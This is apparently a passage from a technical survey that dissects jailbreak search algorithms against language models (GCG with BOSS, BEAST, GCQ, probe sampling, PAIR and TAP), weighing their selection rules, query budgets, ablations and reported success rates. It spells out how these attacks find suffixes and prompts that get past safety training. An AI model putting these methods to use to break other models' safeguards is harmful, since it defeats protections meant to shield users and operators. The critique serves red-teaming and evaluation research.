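The idea resembles successive halving, a method for tuning machine-learning models. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) describes it as giving every option an equal share of the budget, discarding the worst half, and repeating until one is left. With eight options and 240 training steps, the method trains all eight for 10 steps each, the best four for 20 more each, and the best two for 40 more each. Each stage uses 80 steps, and the winner receives 70 in total, compared with 30 under an equal split.

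Early losses can put the options in the wrong order. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that if two options would end at losses of 0.4 and 1.0, their current losses are sure to be in the right order once each is within 0.3 of its final value, which is half the gap between the final values. But nobody knows the final values in advance, or how quickly the losses approach them, so no budget is large enough to confirm that the best option was picked. BOSS makes its cut after 30 steps, when GCG losses are usually still falling fast, so the risk of a wrong order is considerable. Keeping four results and leaving the other six eligible for the final choice reduces this risk. Jamieson and Talwalkar's guarantee also assumes that each option has a fixed sequence of losses, whereas continuing a GCG search with different random draws would give different losses.

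### Three selection signals

Xiao and colleagues also changed how the search ranks its results. They optimise one suffix for 20 goals at once, and GCG normally ranks suffixes by their average loss over the goals. An easy goal still adds to the average loss after the attack has succeeded on it, because the chosen output never reaches a probability of 100%. The search can therefore keep reducing the loss on easy goals without making progress on the hard ones.

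BOSS uses three signals, all measured on the model whose weights guide the search:

- the average loss over all the goals
- the average loss over the hardest half of the goals, meaning those with the highest losses for that suffix
- coverage, the share of goals whose loss is at or below a threshold

Coverage works as a gate. A suffix passes if its coverage is within a set tolerance of the best in the group. BOSS then rescales each of the two averages so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and ranks the suffixes that passed by a weighted sum:

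score = 0.45 × average loss + 0.20 × loss on the hardest half

The lowest score wins. The weights needn't add up to one, since only their ratio affects the order.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tester wants one suffix that makes a chatbot answer four questions in rhyme. The coverage threshold is a loss of 1.5, and the tolerance is 25 percentage points.

| Suffix | Loss on each question | Average | Hardest half | Coverage | Score |
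|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1, 0.1, 1.7, 1.7 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 50% | 0.18 |
| Q | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 3.1 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 75% | 0.50 |
| R | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 100% | 0.45 |

P has the best average loss and R has the worst. But P fails the gate, and R then beats Q because its loss on the hardest half is lower. P also has the lowest weighted score, so it would have won without the gate. The gate's effect depends heavily on the threshold and the tolerance, and Xiao and colleagues report neither.

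BOSS uses these signals only to pick the four survivors and the final suffix. Within each short search, it still selects candidates by average loss in every round, so the bias towards easy goals remains for all 500 steps.

### Results

Xiao and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama 2 7B and tested them on 200 goals, on that model and seven others. They applied BOSS to GCG, to I-GCG, and to GJO, a variant with a less restrictive loss. Each search submits one final suffix, so BOSS gets no extra attempts. Adding BOSS to GCG raised success on Llama 2 from 43.7% to 78.7%.

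They also tested two partial versions, both of which run the ten short searches. The first uses the new signals to pick the four survivors and average loss to pick the final suffix. The second swaps these criteria.

| Search and models tested | One long run | New signals pick survivors | New signals pick final suffix | Full BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Llama 2 | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
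| GCG, seven others | 52.7% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| I-GCG, Llama 2 | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| I-GCG, seven others | 54.6% | 55.6% | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| GJO, Llama 2 | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |
| GJO, seven others | 58.8% | 58.7% | 66.0% | 73.5% |

The figures for the seven others are simple averages of the rates that Xiao and colleagues give for each model. Xiao and colleagues print averages that differ from these by up to 5.4 points and do not explain the difference.

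The gains were uneven across models. With GCG, BOSS raised success from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 49.8% to 82.2% on Yi 1.5 9B. The gains were much smaller on Vicuna 7B (73.8% to 75.0%) and Gemma 7B (5.8% to 7.2%). With I-GCG, success on Mistral 7B fell slightly, from 90.5% to 90.2%. A low loss on Llama 2 is evidently a poor predictor of success on Gemma, even when the search on Llama 2 is broader.

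In a second set of experiments, Xiao and colleagues optimised the suffixes on Yi. With GCG, success on Yi rose from 70.5% to 81.0%, and average success on seven other models rose from 43.1% to 63.4%. With GJO, success on Yi rose only from 71.5% to 72.5%. According to the caption of the table with these results, its standard deviations are placeholders, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

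### Breadth or better selection

The paper's title credits breadth, but its experiments don't isolate the effect of breadth. They don't include the version that would, which runs ten short searches and uses average loss for both choices.

The partial versions isolate the effect of selection. For GCG on Llama 2, each differs from full BOSS in one choice. Full BOSS uses the new signals to choose both the survivors and the final result, and reaches 78.7%. That is 23.7 points more than using them only for the survivors (55.0%) and 13.5 more than using them only for the final choice (65.2%). On the seven other models, the final choice matters most for all three methods. When that choice is based on average loss, ten short searches with I-GCG do hardly better than one long run, and with GJO they do no better.

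If the effects of the two uses of the signals simply add up, the missing version of GCG would score roughly 55.0 + 65.2 − 78.7 = 41.5% on Llama 2, slightly below the long run's 43.7%. The same sum gives 42.0% for I-GCG, well above its long run's 29.8%, and 56.9% for GJO, below its long run's 64.3%. The assumption may be wrong. A good survivor is wasted if the final rule doesn't select its results, so the two choices may help more together than separately, in which case these estimates are too low. But nothing here suggests that breadth alone produced the large gains.

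Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of starting searches while holding the total at 500 steps. Success on the seven other models was generally higher with several searches than with one, and often peaked at about ten. More searches leave fewer steps for continuing the best one. At 30 steps each, for example, sixteen searches would leave only 20 steps, which probably explains why the gains didn't keep growing.

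This experiment favours breadth, but only in combination with the new signals. A single starting search leaves almost no candidates to choose between using those signals. A fairer comparison, which Xiao and colleagues didn't try, would be one long run that saves a suffix about every 35 steps and applies the same three signals to the fourteen it has saved. Liao and Sun's results suggest that this could recover many of the successes GCG missed, since they were often among its own past survivors.

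The timings raise another doubt: BOSS with GCG took 195 minutes and the single run took 471, although both ran for 500 steps with the same batch size. Xiao and colleagues credit the staged search, but dividing 500 steps into stages doesn't make each step faster. The two versions must differ in some other way, perhaps in how many searches run in parallel. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to say that they used the same number of steps than the same amount of compute.

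The long runs may also have been weak baselines. I-GCG was published as an improvement on GCG, yet here its long run did worse on Llama 2, 29.8% against GCG's 43.7%. Zou and colleagues reported 84% on unseen goals for a GCG suffix optimised on the same model. They used four times as many candidates per round and a different set of goals, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but their result suggests that a single long run can do much better than 43.7%.

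Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 2025, on which BOSS raised GCG's success rate from 44.8% to 56.7%. Newer models may well resist this kind of attack better. Tan and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests against Qwen2.5 0.5B, 39.9% against Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% against GPT-OSS 20B, with GPT-4o as judge. They attribute the decline to model size, but the three models also come from different developers, and each run evaluated only 20,000 candidates, less than a tenth of the original number. Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison covers newer models at the full budget but doesn't include BOSS, so we don't know whether ten short searches would beat one long one on those models.

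## A beam or a buffer of several candidates

GCG keeps only one suffix per round, so it can lose good ones it has already found. A search can instead keep several candidates, either in a beam, which holds only the best from the latest round, or in a buffer, which holds the best found so far from any round.

In this example with invented numbers, a tester wants a chatbot to answer in rhyme. A lower loss is better. The search keeps two candidates after each round and makes two children from each.

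| Candidate | Parent | Loss | Beam after round 2 | Buffer after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (round 1) | none | 2.0 | drops | keeps |
| B (round 1) | none | 3.0 | drops | drops |
| A1 (round 2) | A | 2.6 | keeps | drops |
| A2 (round 2) | A | 3.4 | drops | drops |
| B1 (round 2) | B | 2.2 | keeps | keeps |
| B2 (round 2) | B | 3.8 | drops | drops |

In round 3, both searches make children from B1. The beam also makes children from A1, even though A1 is worse than its parent, A, while the buffer goes back to A and tries two new changes. In that round, the buffer therefore misses any very low loss that is one change away from A1, but it can find a different change to A that works, which the beam would miss. Going back to A is pointless if the search has already tried every permitted change to it.

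*BeamAttack* (2023), a word-replacement attack on classifiers, falls between a beam and a buffer. It goes through a text one word at a time and generates children from every survivor, as a beam does, but it chooses the next survivors from the parents and children together. Keeping a parent leaves the current word unchanged, so the search doesn't have to accept a replacement that only makes the attack worse.

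### BEAST, a beam that only adds tokens

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, introduced a beam search called BEAST. It needs the target model's output probabilities but no gradients, and it writes the suffix from left to right:

1. Sample k₁ different tokens from the target model's own predictions of what comes next after the user's request. Each one starts a candidate.
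2. For each of the k₁ survivors, sample k₂ next tokens in the same way and append each to its own copy.
3. Measure the loss of all k₁ × k₂ new candidates.
4. Keep the k₁ with the lowest loss and return to step 2, until the suffix reaches its full length.

Here k₁ is the width and k₂ the branching factor. BEAST also stores the best candidate from any round and returns it at the end, but never makes new children from it. Because the tokens come from the model's predictions, the suffixes read more like ordinary text than GCG's. But BEAST can't revise a token after placing it, so a poor early choice stays in every descendant. The only protection is a beam wide enough to hold some candidates without that choice.

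Sadasivan and colleagues set k₁ and k₂ to the same number. With both at 3 and a suffix of 40 tokens, BEAST scores about 350 candidates, and it succeeded against Vicuna 7B on 66% of goals at 10 seconds per goal. With both at 15, it scores about 8,800 candidates, about 3% of the 256,000 in a full GCG run, and it succeeded on 98% of goals at 2.65 minutes per goal. Because both settings increased together, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from keeping more survivors and how much from giving each one more children.

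Success rates were far lower on Llama 2 7B, at 9% after one minute and 12% after two. The judge was also lenient, counting a success if any of five responses per goal lacked a refusal phrase. By that test, 43% of the requests succeeded on Mistral 7B with no attack, and 93% on Guanaco 7B.

BEAST did badly in a comparison at equal compute. *Claudini* (2026) ran 33 existing attack methods on the harmless task of making a model output ten random tokens. Averaged over five models, BEAST ended with a loss of 13.58 and GCG with 4.43. *Claudini* warns that a low rank needn't mean a weak method, because the comparison removed features designed for jailbreaking, but it lists BEAST among the methods that had no such features. More likely, the task suits BEAST poorly, because the plausible next words it samples are probably not the ones that make a model output random tokens.

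### Keeping the survivors different

Cardoso and colleagues compared BEAST and GCG on feature visualisation, the search for text that activates a chosen feature, using 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. BEAST had a width of 128 and a branching factor of 32. GCG ran six separate searches, and only the best result counted. GCG found the stronger text for 56.4% of the features. It did better than BEAST in the model's early layers, but BEAST did slightly better in the last ones.

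Adding tokens only at the end is especially limiting here because Cardoso and colleagues measure the activation at the last token. Suppose a feature responds to the word "magnet", and more strongly when the words before it are about physics. Once BEAST has added "magnet", it can't go back and change the earlier words to strengthen the response. It can only add another token, and the activation is then measured at that token instead, so BEAST may end up producing "magnet magnet magnet".

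The two methods often failed on different features, and Cardoso and colleagues combine them in their method, ADAPT. It starts with three separate beams, which can also insert tokens in the middle of a text, and then edits the results for 25 rounds. Some rounds use GCG's gradient shortlist, and others sample replacements from the model's predictions because the shortlist had proved noisy. The shortlisted changes that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across gradient ranks, although the largest gains clustered near the top.

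ADAPT keeps both old and new candidates. Each of its three groups has two places reserved for its best texts from any round, and these places act as a small buffer. The other places go to the candidates that most improve on their group's previous best, with a cap on how many each group can take. ADAPT found stronger text than GCG for 70.4% of the features and than BEAST for 84.0%. Cardoso and colleagues didn't test ADAPT without the separate groups or the reserved places, so we don't know how much these contributed to the results.

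There is some reason to think that separation helps. The candidates with the lowest losses tend to be near-copies of one another, and a search that keeps only those has less variety than its width suggests. Cardoso and colleagues make this criticism of EPO, an older method that selects its survivors from one common pool and lost to GCG on 63.2% of the features. (EPO also spends some of its effort on making the text fluent, so the comparison isn't clean.)

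*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Its search produced 1,024 candidates in each of 600 rounds and could try 100 of them in total as jailbreaks. Choosing all 100 by loss gave a success rate of about 78%. Choosing 50 by loss and filling the other 50 places with the best suffixes from randomly selected rounds gave 86%. Both versions made the same number of attempts, so extra attempts don't explain the higher rate.

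### Greedy Coordinate Query, a buffer behind a proxy filter

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, adapted GCG for a target model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), tries to make the target output an exact string, which is harder than getting any compliant answer. It still needs the target's output probabilities to compute the loss. Against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, one round went as follows:

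1. Take the suffix with the lowest loss from a buffer of 128.
2. Make 8,192 neighbours of it, each by changing one random token to another random token.
3. Score all the neighbours on a proxy model, Mistral 7B, and keep the 32 with the lowest loss.
4. Score those 32 on the target model.
5. Put each one in the buffer if its loss is no higher than the worst loss there, and remove the worst suffix to make room.

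The proxy therefore discards 99.6% of the neighbours without querying the target. It only has to give a useful ranking of suffixes that differ by one token, and doesn't have to be vulnerable to the same suffixes as the target. Mistral 7B was a base model without safety training, so a suffix optimised on it alone would have been of little use against the target.

The buffer also makes scoring cheaper. Each token of the chosen output can add to the loss but never reduce it, so GCQ stops scoring a candidate once its running total exceeds the worst loss in the buffer. Suppose that worst loss is 9.0, and the first three tokens of an eight-token output contribute 4.1, 3.0 and 2.4. The total is already 9.5, so the candidate can't enter the buffer whatever the other five tokens contribute. Stopping early reduced the cost of the attack by about 30%. It saved money because Hayase and colleagues paid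 to score the output token by token. A local model gives all the terms in one pass, so stopping early would save nothing.

Hayase and colleagues give early stopping as the main reason for keeping a buffer. That is an odd reason to keep 128 suffixes, because a smaller buffer would let GCQ stop scoring candidates sooner. With room for only one suffix, GCQ could reject a candidate as soon as its running loss total exceeded the best loss so far. A large buffer is useful only if the search returns to the other suffixes in it.

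It is unclear whether GCQ does. The paper's text describes a buffer of "unexplored" candidates, which implies that a suffix leaves once GCQ has made neighbours from it. But the printed pseudocode removes only the worst suffix, so the best one stays, and GCQ makes new random neighbours from it every round until one of them beats it. In the example at the start of this section, the search would keep changing A until it got below 2.0, and would never return to B. A suffix that isn't the best when it enters the buffer can never become the best later, because better ones are never removed before it. So GCQ as printed is a greedy search with one active candidate, and the only effect of the other 127 is to make scoring stop later.

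The version in the text also has a problem. It would remove the best suffix after one round, which tries only about 1% of that suffix's possible neighbours. Hayase and colleagues don't say which version they ran or compare buffer sizes, so their results are evidence about the value of querying the target but say little about the value of a buffer.

### Search on the target against pure transfer

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker optimises a suffix entirely on a proxy and then sends it to the target. Hayase and colleagues compared this with GCQ, using Vicuna 13B as the proxy and Vicuna 7B as the target. On 574 strings, pure transfer never succeeded and GCQ succeeded 38.8% of the time.

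The comparison uses matching models but unequal budgets. GCQ could score 512 candidates on the target in each of 500 rounds, whereas the transfer attack submitted one final suffix per goal. One failure on each of 574 goals doesn't show that thousands of transferred suffixes would all fail. A better control would have sent the target a large batch of suffixes from the proxy run, as Liao and Sun did with the candidates that GCG normally discards. Still, a transfer attack gets no information about which suffixes came close, and that information should matter more when only an exact string counts.

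Against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, GCQ succeeded on 79.6% of goals for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. Hayase and colleagues designed the starting text to favour the chosen output, and it was enough on its own for 28% of the goals, so the search succeeded on about 72% of the remaining goals within 10 cents and 81% within 20. When they repeated the experiment on 20 goals with random starting text, only two succeeded.

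These prices cover only the calls to OpenAI, not the 8,192 proxy evaluations in each round. They are also out of date, because the target model is from 2023 and in 2024 OpenAI changed how its service reports output probabilities, which made the attack much more expensive.

GCQ can also run without a proxy. It then tries one random replacement at each suffix position, finds the position where the loss fell most, and uses the rest of the round's queries there. On Vicuna 7B, this did about 30% better than the original GCG for the same number of loss queries, without using gradients. AutoPrompt picks its one position at random, which may be why it did so much worse than GCG.

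### Probe sampling

GCQ has no way to notice that its proxy is ranking candidates badly. Probe sampling, the method that Zhao and colleagues devised to speed up GCG, checks the proxy in every round. Their target was Llama 2 7B and their usual proxy was GPT-2, which is more than 50 times smaller:

1. Score all 512 candidates on the proxy.
2. Score a random 32 of them, the probe set, on the target.
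3. Compare how the two models rank those 32, and compute an agreement score α.
4. Take the candidates that the proxy ranks best, (1 − α) × 512 / 8 of them, and score them on the target.
5. Keep whichever candidate has the lowest loss on the target, from either the probe set or step 4.

The agreement score is

α = 1 − 3 × Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

where k is the size of the probe set and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Take a probe set of four. If the models agree except that they swap the first two places, Σd² is 2 and α is 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, Σd² is 20 and α is 0. In a batch of 512, an α of 0.9 leaves six candidates for step 4 and an α of 0 leaves 64.

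Zhao and colleagues report an average α of 0.45 for GPT-2, which leaves about 35. The target then scores about 67 candidates per round instead of 512. The time per round fell from 9.2 seconds to 2.6, and the success rate rose from 69% to 81%. (Under the formula above, two unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average, so 0.45 would make GPT-2 slightly worse than chance. The paper's pseudocode uses the ordinary Spearman correlation, on which unrelated rankings score 0, and the reported figures probably do too.)

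When the proxy and the target rank candidates differently, the usual harm is that the filter discards the best candidate and the search continues with a worse one. Proxy errors can't make a bad candidate look good, because the target scores every candidate that remains. The probe set also ensures that at least 32 candidates reach the target without being filtered by the proxy. But even at an α of 0, the proxy selects only 64 candidates, and the method never tests the whole batch on the target. A proxy unrelated to the target would in effect reduce GCG's batch from 512 candidates to fewer than 100.

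A high agreement score can also be misleading. It measures agreement on the ranking of 32 random candidates, most of them mediocre, while the search needs only the few best of the 512. A proxy could rank the mediocre candidates correctly and still put the best of the 512 in 200th place. The high α would then leave fewer candidates for the target to check, making it more likely that the best one is dropped.

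Something like this may have happened with Flan-T5. Of the seven proxies that Zhao and colleagues tested, it had the highest average agreement, 0.61, and the lowest success rate, 57%. Plain GCG reached 66% on the same goals, although Zhao and colleagues write that all the proxies beat it. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, had the lowest agreement, 0.35, and the highest success rate, 91%. Relying too heavily on GPT-2 also lowered the success rate, which was 70% with α fixed at 0.9 and 85% with α measured in each round.

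The claim that filtering raises the success rate is doubtful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the filter adds useful randomness to a greedy search, but they also ran a version with a probe set as large as the whole batch. There the target scores essentially every candidate and the proxy has almost no influence, so it should behave like plain GCG. This version took 9.6 seconds per round, about as long as plain GCG, but succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 66% for plain GCG. Some other difference between the two programs, or between the runs, must explain most of that gap, and the same difference could explain the gain from filtering.

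The evidence for the speed-up is better, though its benefit may be modest. In *Claudini*'s comparison at equal compute, probe sampling reached an average loss of 4.10, compared with 4.43 for GCG. It did better on four of the five models and slightly worse on Gemma 2 2B. The differences were small relative to the variation between goals.

Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a toolkit for running GCG, includes a buffer of past suffixes and probe sampling as options. That should make it fairly easy to run the comparison missing from the GCQ paper, which would vary the buffer size while keeping the search and query budget the same.

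## Tree of Attacks with Pruning: two filters in each round

GCG, BEAST and GCQ all need a loss, so an attacker who sees only a chat model's replies usually relies on an attacker model to write the candidates and a judge to rate the replies. Each candidate is a whole message in ordinary language, which takes much more computation to produce than a changed token, so these searches try dozens or hundreds of candidates where GCG tries hundreds of thousands.

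### PAIR: separate chains of rewriting

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It runs several separate chains, and each chain repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate.
2. The target model replies, without seeing any earlier attempt.
3. A judge decides whether the reply meets the goal.
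4. If it doesn't, the attacker model reads the candidate, the reply and the score, notes what to improve, and writes the next candidate.

Each chain in PAIR keeps its whole history, but PAIR never selects among candidates or chains. The attacker model makes one new candidate per round, usually by revising the latest one, even if an earlier one came closer to succeeding. Chains don't share information, and PAIR doesn't drop a chain for doing badly.

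The scores give the attacker model little information. In the main experiments the judge's output was only yes or no, and a chain continues only after a no, so every score in a chain's history is the same. The attacker model therefore has to learn from the wording of the target's replies.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 chains of three rounds each, for at most 90 queries per goal. They kept the chains short because the first or second query was most likely to succeed, with diminishing returns after that. Chains of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Success rates ranged from 88% on Vicuna 13B to 0% on Claude 2.1, with 48% on GPT-4. Like nearly all the 2023 and 2024 targets in this section, these models are long obsolete, so their success rates are useful only for comparing search methods.

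### The TAP loop

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, found two weaknesses in PAIR. Many of its opening candidates took nearly the same approach, probably because each chain started from the same history. And most of its candidates had drifted away from the goal. Their method, TAP, adds branching and two filters:

1. **Branch.** The attacker model writes four new versions of each survivor, working from that survivor's own history.
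2. **Filter by topic.** A judge checks whether each candidate still asks for what the goal asks for. TAP drops the ones that don't, without sending them to the target model.
3. **Query and score.** The target model answers the rest, and the judge rates each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. **Filter by score.** TAP keeps the ten candidates with the highest scores and breaks ties arbitrarily.

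Suppose a shop has told its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, and a tester wants it to explain how a knight moves in chess. One candidate prompt asks for the move as part of a product description. Another asks which chess sets are in stock, which the chatbot would answer without explaining the move. The first filter removes the question about stock before it uses a query. If the chatbot responds to the other prompt by mentioning that knights move in an unusual way, the judge might score the response a 4, and the prompt would probably survive the second filter.

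### How many queries the tree allows

Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP for up to ten rounds with a branching factor of 4 and a width of 10. The first round has one starting point and produces 4 candidates. All of them can survive, so the second round produces 16. From then on ten survivors produce 40 candidates in each of the remaining eight rounds:

4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries

That is the maximum if the first filter removes nothing and no candidate succeeds. Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser bound of 400, which is 10 × 4 × 10. Such a maximum-length run would also need 340 calls to the attacker model, 340 topic checks and 340 ratings, for a total of 1,360 model calls.

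The first filter saves queries to the target model by spending calls to the judge. Without it, each candidate costs one query and one rating. With it, each candidate costs a topic check, and only those that pass cost a query and a rating as well. If q is the share of candidates that are off-topic, the average cost after writing a candidate is

1 + 2(1 − q) calls with the filter, against 2 without it.

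The filter therefore reduces the total number of calls for a given set of candidates only if more than half of them are off-topic. That may well have been true here, given how often PAIR's candidates drifted off-topic. A topic check also takes less compute than a full reply because it needs only a one-word answer.

TAP's settings vary a lot between versions. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems, defaults to a width of 3, a branching factor of 2 and five rounds, and makes the topic check optional. By the same calculation, these defaults allow at most 2 + 4 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24 queries, so two tests that both report TAP results may have had very different query limits.

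TAP's lead over PAIR is also hard to interpret without knowing each method's query budget. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of goals with an average of 22.5 queries, and PAIR on 44% with 47.1. These averages are low largely because a search stops as soon as it succeeds, so they don't show how many queries each method could use. PAIR never succeeded against Llama 2 7B and used exactly 60.0 queries per goal, which was evidently its limit. TAP's limit was higher. Against Claude 3 Opus, a harder target, TAP reached 60% with an average of 116.2 queries, while PAIR reached 24% with 55.0, so some of TAP's advantage there may come simply from longer searches. When people rather than GPT-4 judged the replies, the gap on GPT-4 Turbo narrowed to 76% for TAP against 58% for PAIR.

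### Removing one part at a time

Mehrotra and colleagues tested two reduced versions of TAP on GPT-4 Turbo, using 50 goals:

| Version | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the topic filter | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

The topic filter more than halved the number of queries. Its effect on success is less certain, because the success rates of 84% and 72% differ by only six of the 50 goals, which could easily be due to chance.

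The gap for branching is much larger, but the version without branching was at an unusual disadvantage. A single chain uses far fewer queries than a tree, so Mehrotra and colleagues ran it 40 times per goal and counted a success if any run succeeded. It failed on 52% of goals, and all 40 runs must have been used on each of those. The average was 33.1 queries per goal, so even if every query went to the failed goals, each of them received at most 33.1 / 0.52 ≈ 64 queries, or 1.6 per run, although each run could last ten rounds.

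The topic filter probably explains this. A chain has only one candidate at a time, so it ends if the filter drops that candidate. If, for example, 60% of candidates are off-topic, a chain has a 60% chance of ending in each round, while a survivor with four children has only a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of losing them all, assuming the four are independent. Branching therefore helps partly by making the filter less likely to end the search. The 48% is the result for 40 mostly very short chains, so it is weak evidence of how 40 chains would perform with several rounds of feedback each.

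### How off-topic candidates crowd out useful ones

Without the topic filter, TAP may succeed less often even though it sends more candidates. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that the search still keeps only ten, so off-topic candidates can displace useful ones.

The scoring scale makes this worse, because a refusal and an irrelevant reply both score 1. In the chess example, a refusal to explain the knight's move would get the same score as a helpful list of chess sets.

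If 30 of the 40 candidates in a round are off-topic and all 40 score 1, picking ten at random keeps only 2.5 on-topic candidates on average, with about a 3.5% chance of keeping none. With the topic filter, all ten on-topic candidates survive, and the round uses 10 queries instead of 40.

Off-topic candidates also harm later rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues observed that the next candidate was up to 50% more likely to be off-topic after an off-topic candidate than after an on-topic one. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the attacker model learned to stop writing off-topic candidates by seeing them fail. A language model tends to continue in the manner of its history, so a kept candidate whose history has drifted off topic is a poor starting point.

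*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains attacker models, gives similar evidence. It grows trees of conversations and removes branches that are malformed or off-topic, and it found both rules crucial against all its target models. With the rules in place, growing a tree gave an attack success rate 9.8 percentage points higher on average than a version without a tree.

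### Other judges and coarser scores

TAP's judge has more work than PAIR's. It removes off-topic candidates, ranks the rest, provides feedback for the attacker model and decides when to stop. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 in this role and measured the final success rate with GPT-4 in every case. These are the results on GPT-4 Turbo:

| Judge used during the search | Topic filter | Success | Average queries |
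|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, scores from 1 to 10 | yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | yes | 86% | 23.4 |
| Llama Guard, a small safety classifier | no | 26% | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 4% | 4.4 |
| Check for refusal phrases | no | 4% | 5.6 |

The two judges at the bottom failed because they ended searches too soon. The first round has only four candidates, so an average of 4.4 or 5.6 queries means that most searches ended in that round, with a reply that GPT-4 did not count as a success. A false positive does more harm than a false negative because it ends the search, while a false negative wastes queries but still lets the search recover.

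Llama Guard did better than those two and reached 62% on Vicuna 13B (the paper's text gives 68%). The Llama Guard version also had no topic filter, so its lower rate isn't due only to Llama Guard's judgement.

When GPT-4 gives only yes-or-no judgments, the search continues only while every answer is no, so all the candidates in a round are tied when TAP chooses its survivors. Suppose five on-topic candidates would score 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 on the finer scale, and the width is two. TAP would keep the first two if it used those scores. With yes-or-no judgments all five tie, and a random choice keeps the best candidate 40% of the time and the best two together 10% of the time.

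With the yes-or-no judge, TAP succeeded on 86% of goals, one goal more than with the finer scale, using about the same number of queries. This suggests that selection by score is not important to TAP, since losing the finer scores should otherwise have hurt its performance.

### Whether selection by score helps

The main ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the second filter, because both reduced versions kept it. Mehrotra and colleagues didn't test a version that picks survivors at random from the on-topic candidates. The yes-or-no test unintentionally comes close to such a version, but it covers only one target model and 50 goals.

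There are other reasons to think that the second filter did little in these experiments. It keeps up to ten candidates, and the first round produces at most four, so it can't remove any until after the second round. By then, a search with no off-topic candidates has already sent 20 queries. The average was 22.5, so many searches must have ended before the filter could have affected them.

Even long searches may not have needed the width limit of ten candidates. Against Llama 2 7B, TAP failed on 96% of goals and used 66.4 queries on average, so failed searches averaged at most about 69 queries, or fewer than seven per round over ten rounds. Unless many of those searches ended early because every candidate was off-topic, rounds usually had fewer than ten candidates left to score.

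The program may also have differed from the printed algorithm. Without the topic filter, a failed search should use all 340 queries. Since 28% of goals failed, the average should be at least 0.28 × 340 ≈ 95 queries, but Mehrotra and colleagues report 55.4.

PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.tap*, a third-party version of TAP, suggests one explanation. Its topic filter also cuts the candidates to the width before querying. At TAP's settings, that allows at most 4 + 9 × 10 = 94 queries, which would fit an average of 55.4 but can't explain TAP's average of 116.2 against Claude 3 Opus.

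In PandaGuard's version, the second filter removes nothing at these settings, because it keeps up to ten candidates and no more than ten ever reach the target model. The judge's scores still go to the attacker model as feedback, but list order, not those scores, determines which candidates survive. The code shuffles the candidates to break ties at random, but then undoes the shuffle by sorting candidates with equal scores by their list positions. If ten survivors produce 40 on-topic candidates, the code keeps the last one written from each survivor, so the tree becomes ten separate chains, much like PAIR's.

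*OrchJail* (2026), an attack on image-generating agents that use tools, tested selection more directly by replacing a judge's ranking with a random pick. Ranking mainly saved queries in this attack. The version without it needed more queries than any other in the ablation, but removing the guidance about why earlier candidates had worked reduced the success rate most.

*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) found a clearer benefit on a harmless task. Its system writes data-analysis reports in stages and prunes drafts at each stage. Random pruning gave substantially worse reports than pruning by a judge's score, and the average score fell as the system pruned more. Pruning only at the last stage also did worse than pruning throughout. The drafts presumably differ in quality from the start, so a judge can rank them, which it can't do when a target model refuses everything.

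*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how ties can make selection look better than it is. It forks a model's computation into branches and prunes them using a probe, a small model that reads the internal state. On nine tasks the probes hadn't seen in training, a best branch survived 96 of 99 pruning decisions. But on 35 of all 48 tasks, every branch earned the same reward, so any rule would have kept a best one. Only about five tasks could show a difference between the probe and random pruning. An attack paper that reports how often its filter kept a good candidate also needs to check how often the candidates tied.

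### Whether a single beam becomes too uniform

Selecting by score can also reduce variety. With a branching factor of 4, one candidate can have up to 16 descendants two rounds later, enough to fill all ten places. Mehrotra and colleagues wanted the candidates TAP keeps to use different approaches, but the algorithm doesn't require this.

Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, tried to prevent this by running six TAP searches side by side. Each search had its own beam, so its candidates competed only with one another. Each also had its own persona, an invented person whose background shaped how the attacker model wrote, and two "strategy cards" describing ways to rephrase a request. GPT-OSS 120B was both the target and the judge.

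The successful candidates from a single TAP beam relied heavily on role-play, while those from the six persona beams were spread more evenly over the strategies. But in PAIR, where the chains were separate, Chao and colleagues found that instructions built around role-play produced 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna. Selection can produce this kind of concentration, but so can the attacker model's instructions or what works on the target model.

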